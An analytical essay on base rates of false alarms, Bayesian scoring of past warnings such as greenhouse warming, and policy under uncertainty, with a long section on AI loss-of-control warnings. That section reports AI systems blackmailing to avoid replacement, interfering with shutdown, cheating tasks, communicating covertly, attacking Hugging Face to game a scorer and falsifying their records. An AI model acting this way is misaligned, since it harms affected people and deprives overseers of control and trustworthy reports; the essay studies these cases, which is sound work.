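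Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized the "real" category instead. He argued that the 2007 paper had labelled highly uncertain risks as real even where nobody had demonstrated any harm, sometimes because no safe dose was known and sometimes because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. He wrote that these criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which might explain why the paper found so few false alarms.

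The sorting rules also favoured precaution. Hansen and Tickner required high confidence that there was no harm before calling an alarm false, but they did not require the same confidence before calling a risk real. They also took a side in the argument. Writing in a volume that argues for precaution, they concluded that fear of false positives is "misplaced". A later chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, blames much of the opposition on "vested interests". But Hansen and Tickner published the whole list so that others could redo the work, and they accepted that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

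These 88 cases would not give a base rate even if they were sorted perfectly, because critics picked them as examples of overreaction. Such a list should contain far more false alarms than a fair sample would, which makes the 28 real risks the most informative number in the study. Some of them are hard to dispute, such as second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Critics also listed global warming in 1994 and 1995, and one book listed the destruction of the ozone layer years after researchers had traced the Antarctic hole to chlorine. Anyone who used such lists in 1995 to estimate how often warnings fail would have counted both as failures.

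### A count that found no true alarms

Green (2011) reached the opposite result in an unpublished manuscript, *The Global Warming Alarm*. Kesten Green, working with the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, wanted to predict how the alarm over global warming would turn out. He searched the literature and asked experts for similar episodes, received 71 suggestions, and kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of human catastrophe and people had called for strong action. He judged none of the 26 forecasts accurate. Governments had acted in 23 cases, and by his account the action did harm in 20.

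In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew about. He had worked on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. He liked the method but thought the coding was badly wrong.

| Alarm | Hansen and Tickner | Green and Armstrong | Gelman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines and cancer | Undecided | Wrong, with the effect in the opposite direction | No effect |
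| Radon in homes and lung cancer | Real risk | Wrong, with the effect in the opposite direction | Several thousand extra cancers a year in the US |

Taken literally, the coding for radon implies that the gas protects people from cancer. Gelman also doubted that either case belonged with global warming, since both risks are limited in scale. If two teams can record opposite answers for radon, much of the difference between their totals comes from how each team classified the cases.

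Even taken at face value, Green's result would not justify treating new alarms as certainly false. If 1 alarm in 20 were real, all 26 would be false about a quarter of the time. If 1 in 10 were real, that would still happen about 6 percent of the time. A standard correction for small samples adds one real alarm and one false alarm to the count, which changes the estimated share of real alarms from 0 out of 26 to 1 out of 28.

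### A list drawn up before the answers were in

The best-designed count is by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who drew on a collection of public controversies over technology that Edward Lawless published in 1977. A generation later, Mazur took 31 of them, dating from 1948 to 1971, and judged them using later knowledge. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, 18 were valid warnings and 13 were not. Lawless chose the cases when the outcomes of many were still unclear, so he had less chance to favour false alarms or valid warnings.

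Mazur also looked for features that separated the two groups. Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from officials or campaigners, and when it did not arrive amid other health scares. Heavy publicity made no difference. These patterns are suggestive, but Mazur found them in the same 31 cases they describe, so they need testing on others. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT fits neither pattern, because she wrote as a journalist and her readers already remembered the scares over cranberries and thalidomide.

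His 58 percent is also not a base rate for predicted catastrophes, because the warnings were about threats to health, often from a single product or chemical, and few people expected any of them to end civilization. Some of his verdicts are open to dispute. For example, he judged the cranberry scare of 1959 false, while Hansen and Tickner left it undecided.

People who worry about AI have asked for a proper dataset of past predictions that a technology would cause catastrophe, but nobody appears to have published one. Such a dataset would record, for example, whether the people building the technology shared the fear and whether the argument could have survived scrutiny at the time.

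Weather forecasters do have such a record, because they check their warnings against what happened. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on how to score warnings, reports that 76 percent of American tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms. It argues that the usual scoring misrepresents forecasters' skill and proposes counting close calls separately. Even with that false alarm rate, people don't generally treat tornado warnings as something to ignore.

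Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, put numbers on the fable. If the boy is right to call whenever the chance of a wolf reaches 10 percent, as many as 90 percent of his calls may be false. The villagers stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of about 67 percent. A high share of false alarms therefore justifies assigning each new warning a low probability, but not ignoring it.

### What every list leaves out

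Forgotten false alarms make warnings look more reliable than they are. Scares linking coffee to pancreatic cancer, or nightlights to leukaemia, leave little trace once news coverage stops, so a list compiled from history books will miss most of them.

*Forgotten true alarms* have the opposite effect. People stop thinking of a warning as a warning once they get used to what it predicted. *The doomers were right* gives the example of easier divorce, which opponents said would lead to more divorces. It did, but few people would count that as an accurate prediction, because many no longer regard more divorces as a disaster.

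*Averted harms* also make warnings look worse. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. The US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the reaction. Twenty years later cured meat contained about a fifth as much nitrite. Critics then called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares" of recent times.

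Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms were real. Responses averted the harm in 8 of the 20, and people now remember those 8 as false alarms. People have forgotten 4 of the other 12, which leaves 8 on record as true. If people also remember 32 of the 80 alarms that were false, the record has 8 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 1 in 6 is true. If they remember only 8 of the 80, it has 8 true and 16 false, or 1 in 3. The actual rate is 1 in 5. Correcting a real record this way requires knowing how many alarms people have forgotten.

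### From a starting rate to a probability

A starting rate is only where the estimate begins. Suppose that 1 theoretical alarm in 20 is real, which is an invented figure, though compatible even with Green's count. The odds are then 1 to 19. Suppose also that a reader can apply three tests, and that real risks pass each test three times as often as false ones, 60 percent of the time against 20 percent. Each pass multiplies the odds by three:

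odds after three passes = (1 × 3 × 3 × 3) to 19 = 27 to 19, or about 59 percent.

In an example with a thousand alarms, 50 are real and 950 false. After one test, 30 real and 190 false ones remain. After two, 18 and 38 remain, and after three, about 11 and 8. Most of the real risks have failed a test by then, so failing one does not show that a warning is false. At these rates, a failure halves the odds that a warning is real, because 40 percent of real risks fail each test and 80 percent of false alarms do.

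The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes the tests are independent. If a warning that passes one test is certain to pass the other two, the three passes count as one, and the odds are 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If the three passes are worth two independent tests, the odds are 9 to 19, or about 32 percent. Tests overlap whenever they rely on the same people, data or assumptions. For example, a campaigner's ten arguments should not multiply the odds ten times if they all depend on one computer model.

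The factor of three is also invented, but Mazur's findings suggest it is not absurd. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing their ordinary work were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. If each group supplied half of his cases, learning that a warning came from scientists would multiply the odds that it was true by about 2.5.

### Greenhouse warming at five dates

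The same method can score greenhouse warming on what scientists knew at the time. The claim scored here is that burning fuel will warm the planet substantially, not that the warming will be a disaster. Having a mechanism hardly separated the eight alarms in the last section, and most of them came with some kind of number, so the tests need to be stricter:

- Had anyone answered the main objections to the physics, to the satisfaction of specialists?
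- Did independent calculations agree roughly on how much warming to expect?
- Had anyone observed an early sign that specialists accepted?

A pass multiplies the odds by 3 and a failure by ½. Where the evidence was missing or mixed, the odds stay the same.

| Date | Physics objections | Size of the warming | Early sign | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Failed: nobody had answered Ångström | Open: only Arrhenius had calculated it | Open: no reliable CO2 record | ½ |
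| 1938 | Open: Hulburt and Callendar had replied, but few noticed or agreed | Open: estimates ran from 2 to 6°C | Open: specialists thought the recent warming natural | 1 |
| 1956 | Passed: Kaplan and Plass | Open: Plass had left out changes in vapour and clouds | Open: CO2 readings were unreliable | 3 |
| 1979 | Passed | Passed: two groups' models and a hand calculation roughly agreed | Passed: CO2 was rising steadily | 27 |
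| 1988, critics' view | Passed | Passed | Passed, but natural swings might explain the warming | 27 |
| 1988, James Hansen's view | Passed | Passed | Passed, and the warming itself counts as a further pass | 81 |

The next table turns these multipliers into probabilities for three starting rates, the last of which is Mazur's share of valid warnings.

| Date | Starting at 1 in 100 | Starting at 1 in 20 | Starting at 18 in 31 |
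|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.5% | 3% | 41% |
| 1938 | 1% | 5% | 58% |
| 1956 | 3% | 14% | 81% |
| 1979 | 21% | 59% | 97% |
| 1988, critics' view | 21% | 59% | 97% |
| 1988, James Hansen's view | 45% | 81% | 99% |

Starting from a rate of 1 in 20, a reader should have given the theory little weight in 1900 and somewhat more in 1956. By 1979 the reader should have thought it more likely true than not, although nobody had yet detected any warming. In 1988 James Hansen and his critics would have differed by about 20 percentage points, a modest gap for such a public dispute.

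Callendar mistook the mainly natural warming of his day for the early sign, so he would have tripled the odds for 1938 and reached a probability of 14 percent.

Two of the passes for 1979 probably overlap, because the answers to the physics objections and the estimates of warming both relied on the same understanding of how gases absorb infrared. If they count as one, the probability falls from 59 to 32 percent. Keeling's CO2 measurements came from different instruments and a different method, so they should count separately. A sceptic in 1979 could also have treated the cooling since 1940 as a failed sign, and halving the odds for that would have lowered the probability from 59 to 42 percent.

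Hindsight also affects the scoring. Someone who knows that the planet warmed will tend to choose tests that the theory passed, and to treat objections as answered when a reader in 1956 would have considered them open. It would be fairer for people to score unlabelled cases without knowing how they ended, though nearly all experts would recognise greenhouse warming.

The starting rate matters about as much as the evidence. Moving from 1 in 100 to Mazur's 18 in 31 multiplies the odds by about 137. Even on James Hansen's view, everything scientists learned between 1900 and 1988 multiplied them by 162. Two people who started from these two rates and agreed on all the climate science in 1979 could therefore have put the probability at 21 and 97 percent, and they could not have used any existing count of past alarms to determine which was closer. The counts rule out only a starting rate of zero,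 which no amount of evidence could raise.

The discount affects p in the earlier rule for when a measure is worth taking. At a starting rate of 1 in 20, a predicted loss of 1,000 should count as 50 before anyone has tested the warning, and as nearly 590 once it has passed three independent tests.

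## What AI warnings predicted and what has been observed

Whether the AI warning passes each of those three tests depends on what people predicted and what researchers have observed since. The main predictions date from 2008 to 2016, before anyone had built an AI system that could work on its own for hours. Most of the relevant observations come from 2025 and 2026.

### Three early predictions

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that a robot built only to play chess would, unless its designers took great care, resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

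The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the same idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Fisher and Severini credit with a huge influence on elite opinion about AI risk. He also predicted that a system with harmful goals would behave well until it was strong enough to defeat its makers, because they would correct it if it misbehaved sooner.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues warned of a narrower problem called reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera instead of cleaning. Researchers had already seen small cases of reward hacking, so Amodei and colleagues were partly extrapolating from experience.

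None of the three gave a date or a rate, so later observations can show that the predicted behaviour occurs, but not that it occurs as often as predicted.

### Misbehaviour in staged tests

Some of the most widely reported cases come from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic described one in the system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails saying a newer model would replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails said the new model shared its values.

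Anthropic had arranged the story so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, so the 84 percent figure doesn't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. In a follow-up on 16 models from several companies, Anthropic also sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written about its situation. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it had concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it had concluded it was in a test. Bostrom's readers could take this as a system behaving better when it thinks someone is watching, but the model may instead have treated an obviously artificial story differently.

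In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested AI models for resistance to shutdown, the early sign named in the earlier comparison of theories. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then made it clear that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the interference stopped, which suggests that the model had misread its priorities. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to, so ambiguous instructions probably don't explain all of the interference.

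Staged tests may differ from real use as much as Koch's tube of CO2 differed from the atmosphere. The problem may be growing, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

### Misbehaviour that nobody set out to provoke

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps that clearly went against its user's intention. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. In 25 of the cases, the agent both went beyond what it was allowed to do and concealed something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught all 44 cases.

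The count of 44 does not show how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only those it thought most interesting. Another 21 cases came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, but this difference probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 percent of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the app worked. Another accidentally saw the correct answer and widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

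METR also studied a more serious risk, that agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside the companies that build them, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected their ability to do so to increase substantially within months.

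The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Under the instructions, each agent had to attack a practice target through one specified weakness, and any other route would count as a failure. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into that way.

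OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the scoring program worked. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one called it malicious and declined to join.

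Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They held back because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

Some of the agents also tried to falsify their own records. At least 20 percent of those whose records METR examined showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7 percent succeeded in falsifying parts of them. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler falsifications.

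The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than a thousand very long records to go through, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. The agreed scope did not cover whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour.

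### What the agents were trying to do

Sceptics have an ordinary explanation for all this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues, as part of a warning, that companies reward models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, so models learn to cheat when the problem is too hard. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), an essay by one of METR's investigators, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for that.

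The facts of the incident largely fit this reading. Whenever the agents wrote about tampering with their records, they aimed to fool the scoring program, not people. METR does not conclude from its earlier cases that agents have coherent long-term goals or are plotting against their makers. The reading fits less well with the fact that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the others. However, the agents recruited for this often had little chance of succeeding at their own tasks by then, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to cooperate in some situations.

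But the ordinary explanation is only a weak objection to Omohundro's prediction. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess breaks into other machines because that helps it win. An agent that attacks a company to pass a test fits this fairly closely. The attack also confirms what Amodei and colleagues wrote about rewards. It does not support Bostrom's further prediction of a system that hides harmful goals until it is strong. Such a system would look well behaved today, so an attack like this could not easily be evidence for it.

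The disagreement is therefore about whether agents that treat rules as obstacles to finishing a task would treat people the same way if they were much more capable, or whether companies would train the habit out of them first. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, expect the second outcome. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw the problems and fixed them. They wrote this eight months before the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the attackers were instances of a newer research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

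Even if the behaviour does extend to people, the most urgent warnings depend on further steps. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces these warnings to an argument set out by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and by Bostrom in 2014, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it produces a superintelligence with lethal goals. El Louadi describes the scenario *AI 2027* as treating disaster within a decade as almost certain, which is unfair because the scenario also has an ending in which people keep control.

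The first link in that chain depends on whether improvements in AI research lead to further improvements. Suppose that better AI tools raise researchers' output by 10 percent, which leads to a further gain of 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on. The gains fade and add up to about 25 percent. If each gain led to another at least as large, the gains would never fade. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that this feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Self-sustaining feedback would make disaster more likely to come soon, but people could also lose control of AI that improved gradually.

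### Whether anyone could refute the strongest warning

Barnett and colleagues direct their main criticism at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's thesis is that AI trained by today's methods will end up with goals alien to ours and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues say this theory predicts nothing about existing systems that could prove it wrong, because a model's bad behavior counts as confirmation and a model that behaves well may be pretending. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of planning to poison everyone.

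Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence, including the blackmail test, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human vices, so they count against the idea of alien goals. That is true, but S.K. observes in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on a discussion forum, that if AI systems have human drives, keeping them safe may be no easier than keeping a nation from committing genocide. S.K. also argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so none would gain anything by trying. This explains why nobody has seen an attempt, but we would also expect to see none if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory were false.

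Another reply is that predictions can be tested only against a rival's predictions. In an invented example, someone who expects disaster gave a 90 percent chance that agents would cheat often by 2026, and someone who thought models were easy to make honest gave 20 percent. If agents do cheat often, the odds favouring the first person's view over the second's are multiplied by 4.5. But if a third person also gave 90 percent and expected no disaster, the same evidence would not change the odds between the first view and the third.

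Barnett and colleagues are in roughly the third position, since they name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 therefore does little to settle their dispute with Yudkowsky, and on this point their view is as hard to refute as his. But the two are not equal, because someone who claims near-certainty about one particular outcome ought to be able to name some unusual consequence that would appear beforehand, much as an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can say where in the sky to look. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. The criticism does not apply to people who put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, because they claim much less.

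Sceptics have made poor predictions too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, catalogue their objections, often with little sympathy. One is from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared designing specific safety mechanisms for AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Researchers now have something like the AI those mechanisms were meant for, and METR's 44 incidents come partly from tests of it and partly from real use.

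### Which year of the climate record AI resembles

The table compares the parts of the climate case at three dates with the warning that people will lose control of AI.

| Part of the case | Warming, 1938 | Warming, 1979 | Warming, 1988 | Loss of control over AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Proposed, and widely doubted | Accepted | Accepted | Proposed, and disputed in its strong form |
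| Growth of the cause | CO2 thought to be rising, on poor data | CO2 measured for two decades | CO2 measured for three decades | Abilities rising fast, on a measure that has reached its limit |
| Size of the effect | Callendar's 2°C per doubling | 1.5 to 4.5°C per doubling | 4.2°C in Hansen's model | No agreed unit |
| Effect observed | Warming, mostly natural | None detected | Warming, with its cause disputed | Cheating and break-ins, with their cause disputed |
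| Fingerprint | None | Predicted | Barely emerging | None agreed |

AI does not match any one column. By 1979 climate scientists had a good theory but had not detected an effect, whereas AI researchers have many observations and a weak theory. The evidence of observed effects in AI is comparable to that for climate in 1988, but the understanding of the mechanism and the size of the effect is comparable to 1938 or earlier. I would put AI closest to 1938, because a reader cannot tell what the observations mean without a theory that specialists accept.

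One difference from 1938 is that thousands of people now study AI, and they can change a model and test it again within days. Hardly anyone was working on CO2 then, and nobody could run an experiment on a second Earth.

### A record like Keeling's

Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements mattered because he used the same method for decades and theory linked carbon dioxide to temperature. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which means it doubled about every five months.

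In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The same instrument can measure CO2 at 315 and 420 parts per million, but measuring longer horizons requires writing longer tasks and finding out how long people need for them. METR had also found in March that its modelling assumptions had inflated recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

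Even a better version of the time horizon would offer only part of what Keeling's carbon dioxide record did. The time horizon measures what a model can do, but there is no formula for predicting from that what the model will try to do, as there is for predicting warming from carbon dioxide.

### A range like Charney's

The AI equivalent of climate sensitivity would be something like the change in how often, or how seriously, agents break rules each time their time horizon doubles, with tasks and supervision held constant. METR's 16 percent could be one point on such a curve. But the curve might shift, because companies retrain their models between measurements, whereas CO2 traps heat in the same way every year. If Barnett and colleagues are right about the effect of retraining, rule-breaking could even fall as time horizons grow.

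Without such a quantity, people rely on forecasts, which differ far more than climate models did. The top of the Charney panel's range was three times the bottom. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely too. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. In a survey published in June by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median date was 2050 among experts who expected AGI this century. The two used different definitions, which explains some of the gap, and temperament may explain some of the rest. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to mood and describes himself as "mildly depressed".

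### A fingerprint

A fingerprint of power-seeking would be behaviour that power-seeking would produce and other explanations would not. The other explanations so far are that the agent is only trying to finish its task, that it misunderstood its instructions, or that it is acting out a story. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one condition at a time.

| Change in the test | What to expect if the agent only wants to finish the task | What to expect if it seeks power for its own sake |
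|---|---|---|
| The task becomes possible by honest means | It mostly stops breaking rules | It continues |
| The task ends | It gives up access it no longer needs | It keeps the access |
| Only people, and no scoring program, check the record | It hides little | It hides as much as before |

The Hugging Face incident was not a controlled test, but it tends to support the middle column. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and they showed no sign of trying to deceive people. Test results could still mislead if a model recognised the test, which is the problem Bostrom's prediction raises. Researchers would have to make the tests hard to tell from ordinary use, or find ways to examine a model's goals directly.

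The scoring from the last section can be applied roughly to the warning that much more capable AI would tend to seek power its makers did not mean to give it. This claim does not include extinction. The first test is open because specialists still dispute the main objections to the theory. The second is also open because nobody has independently calculated the size of the effect, though a sceptic could count that as a failure and halve the odds. Someone who accepts the July attack as an early sign would triple the odds.

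A starting probability of 1 in 20 then becomes about 3 to 14 percent. Greenhouse warming scored the same as of 1900 and 1956. The higher figure calls for caution, because Callendar would have reached it too, by mistaking natural warming for an early sign.

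## What to do before a warning is confirmed

Governments are sometimes right to wait for better evidence when a warning has a 5 percent chance of being true. It depends on how much they would learn by waiting and how much of the harm they could still prevent afterwards. Many people conclude that governments should wait because such a warning will probably prove false, but the low probability is not enough reason on its own.

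### How low a probability can justify action

Under the rule given earlier, a measure is worth taking when the probability times the loss times the preventable share exceeds the cost (p × L × r > K). Suppose the loss is 100 and a measure costing 1 would prevent half of it. The measure saves 50p on average, so it is worth taking when p is above 2 percent.

That calculation compares acting now with never acting. A government could also wait until it knows whether the warning is right, and act only if it is. Suppose waiting is certain to reveal the truth, but by then the same measure can prevent only 30 percent of the loss.

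| | Cost if the warning is true | Cost if it is false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 + 50 = 51 | 1 | 1 + 50p |
| Wait, then act if it is true | 1 + 70 = 71 | 0 | 71p |

Acting now is better than waiting when 1 + 50p is less than 71p, so when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. When p is between 2 and 4.8 percent, acting now is better than never acting, but waiting is better still.

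The numbers are invented, so it matters more how the threshold moves when one assumption changes:

| Changed assumption | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Waiting cuts the preventable share only to 45% | 16.7% |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 2% |
| The loss is 1,000, not 100 | 0.5% |
| Half the cost is recoverable if the warning proves false | 2.4% |
| Governments act on a confirmed warning only half the time | 2.8% |
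| The measure does extra harm of 5 if the warning is false | 23% |

The previous section's rough score for the claim that very capable AI would seek power was 3 to 14 percent, a range that includes the first threshold. A catastrophe would be less likely, since more would have to go wrong.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate model in which the choice to wait or act also depends on weighing what scientists would learn against the opportunities lost by waiting. Waiting can be the best policy if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. The Charney panel had given a reason to expect slow learning, since the ocean could delay noticeable warming until much more was inevitable.

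In July 1977 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, told him that climate change could be catastrophic if left unchecked. Press recommended a policy that was "neither complacent nor panicky" (Henderson, 2020, *Between complacency and panic*). He thought the next decade would be enough time to build a scientific consensus, and officials at the National Academy of Sciences compared the situation to a yellow traffic light. The administration funded research and put off decisions about fossil fuels. A vocal minority objected that waiting too long would make the problem harder to solve.

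Climate research after 1977 produced results, starting with the Charney report in 1979. But the IPCC did not find a discernible human influence on climate until 1995, and emissions kept rising afterward. Waiting for more research is worthwhile only if governments act on what they learn, and no one seems to have said in 1977 what finding would call for action.

### Slowing a technology while learning about it

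Opponents of AI regulation can say they want to wait for evidence before restricting AI, and supporters of a slowdown can say the same about deploying it. Economists have studied the second kind of waiting since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that the prospect of learning more is a reason to put off irreversible development, such as building on wild land.

*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) shows mathematically that the prospect of better information makes people more cautious now only if they have certain kinds of preferences. One reason is that precautions can be irreversible too. A government that closes a power station cannot easily get its money back if the warning proves false.

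*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that raises growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries that adopted it cannot switch back. In this model, an industry should adopt the technology only when the gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the damage if it could not. Gradual adoption is best even for a planner who is not averse to risk, because industries that have not yet adopted the technology avoid the damage.

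"Regulating Transformative Technologies," by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast society should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous. If that chance starts at 10 percent, and a dangerous technology would cause disaster after 20 years on average, the chance falls to about 4 percent after 20 quiet years. Faster growth in the technology's capability can call for slower adoption, because a more capable technology also does more damage when misused. Companies in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

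Years without visible harm are weaker evidence that AI is safe if dangerous systems would behave well until they became powerful. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about a technology at the same speed however widely it is used. Barnett and colleagues, who criticize arguments for AI doom, would reject that assumption because they credit OpenAI's releases with making its models more controllable.

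*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from using a technology and from letting time pass. It proposes a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which regulators adjust as evidence arrives. The cap restrains companies that want to go faster, while letting a company with private reasons for caution go slower. Among policies that regulators would still want to follow later, only this one gives the best worst-case guarantee. Slowing down also gives researchers time to find remedies. But the model assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger, and in the dispute over AI their estimates usually differ.

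### Rules that limit and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues use the term substantive regulation for rules that limit what developers may do with their systems, such as speed limits and bans. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them document their work, report incidents and allow inspections. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

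Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for governments, including a register of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and prompt incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of these goals at least in part, and the United Kingdom had adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

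The earlier example can include reporting rules. If reporting costs 0.1 and reveals the truth early enough for the measure to prevent 45 percent of the loss instead of 30, the average cost is 0.1 + 56p. This is lower than waiting without reporting when p is above about 0.7 percent, and lower than acting at once when p is below 15 percent. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on reporting, provided the reports do reveal the truth sooner.

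Casper and colleagues expect companies to record fewer dangers if no law requires them to. Lawyers advise companies not to put safety worries in writing because a court might see the documents. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which a California appeal court decided in 1981, Ford's internal documents counted against the company. If every developer had to record the dangers it found, and courts could compare those records, a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage for writing problems down.

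One objection is that the 15 requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are far less of a burden than bans, and that the biggest companies have already publicly promised to take the most demanding steps. That answers the objection for OpenAI or Google but not for a small company, which is why many proposals apply only to systems above a threshold of cost or computing power. Such thresholds are a poor measure of danger. Casper and colleagues accept that this is a problem for bans, but they think a registration rule that covers a company it shouldn't only creates some extra paperwork.

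Critics also warn of regulatory creep, in which today's reports become the basis for later restrictions or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from its own information. The reply is strong in principle, and reassuring reports would also count against new rules. But the reply assumes that officials read evidence calmly, which they might not do with an ambiguous report after a frightening incident. The two kinds of rule also overlap, because a process rule that forbids a company to release a system until an outsider has assessed it can work like a ban.

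### How Keeling's record nearly ended

Charles David Keeling's CO2 measurements are a good example of cheap evidence, and they nearly stopped several times. A foundation that car and oil companies had set up to study smog helped fund his early survey of CO2 in California. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) describes what followed.

In November 1958, Keeling's CO2 monitoring was about to end because the money from an international research programme had almost run out. The chemist Hans Suess asked Roger Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 that was meant for Suess's own work on carbon-14. Two years later, Keeling reported that CO2 was rising.

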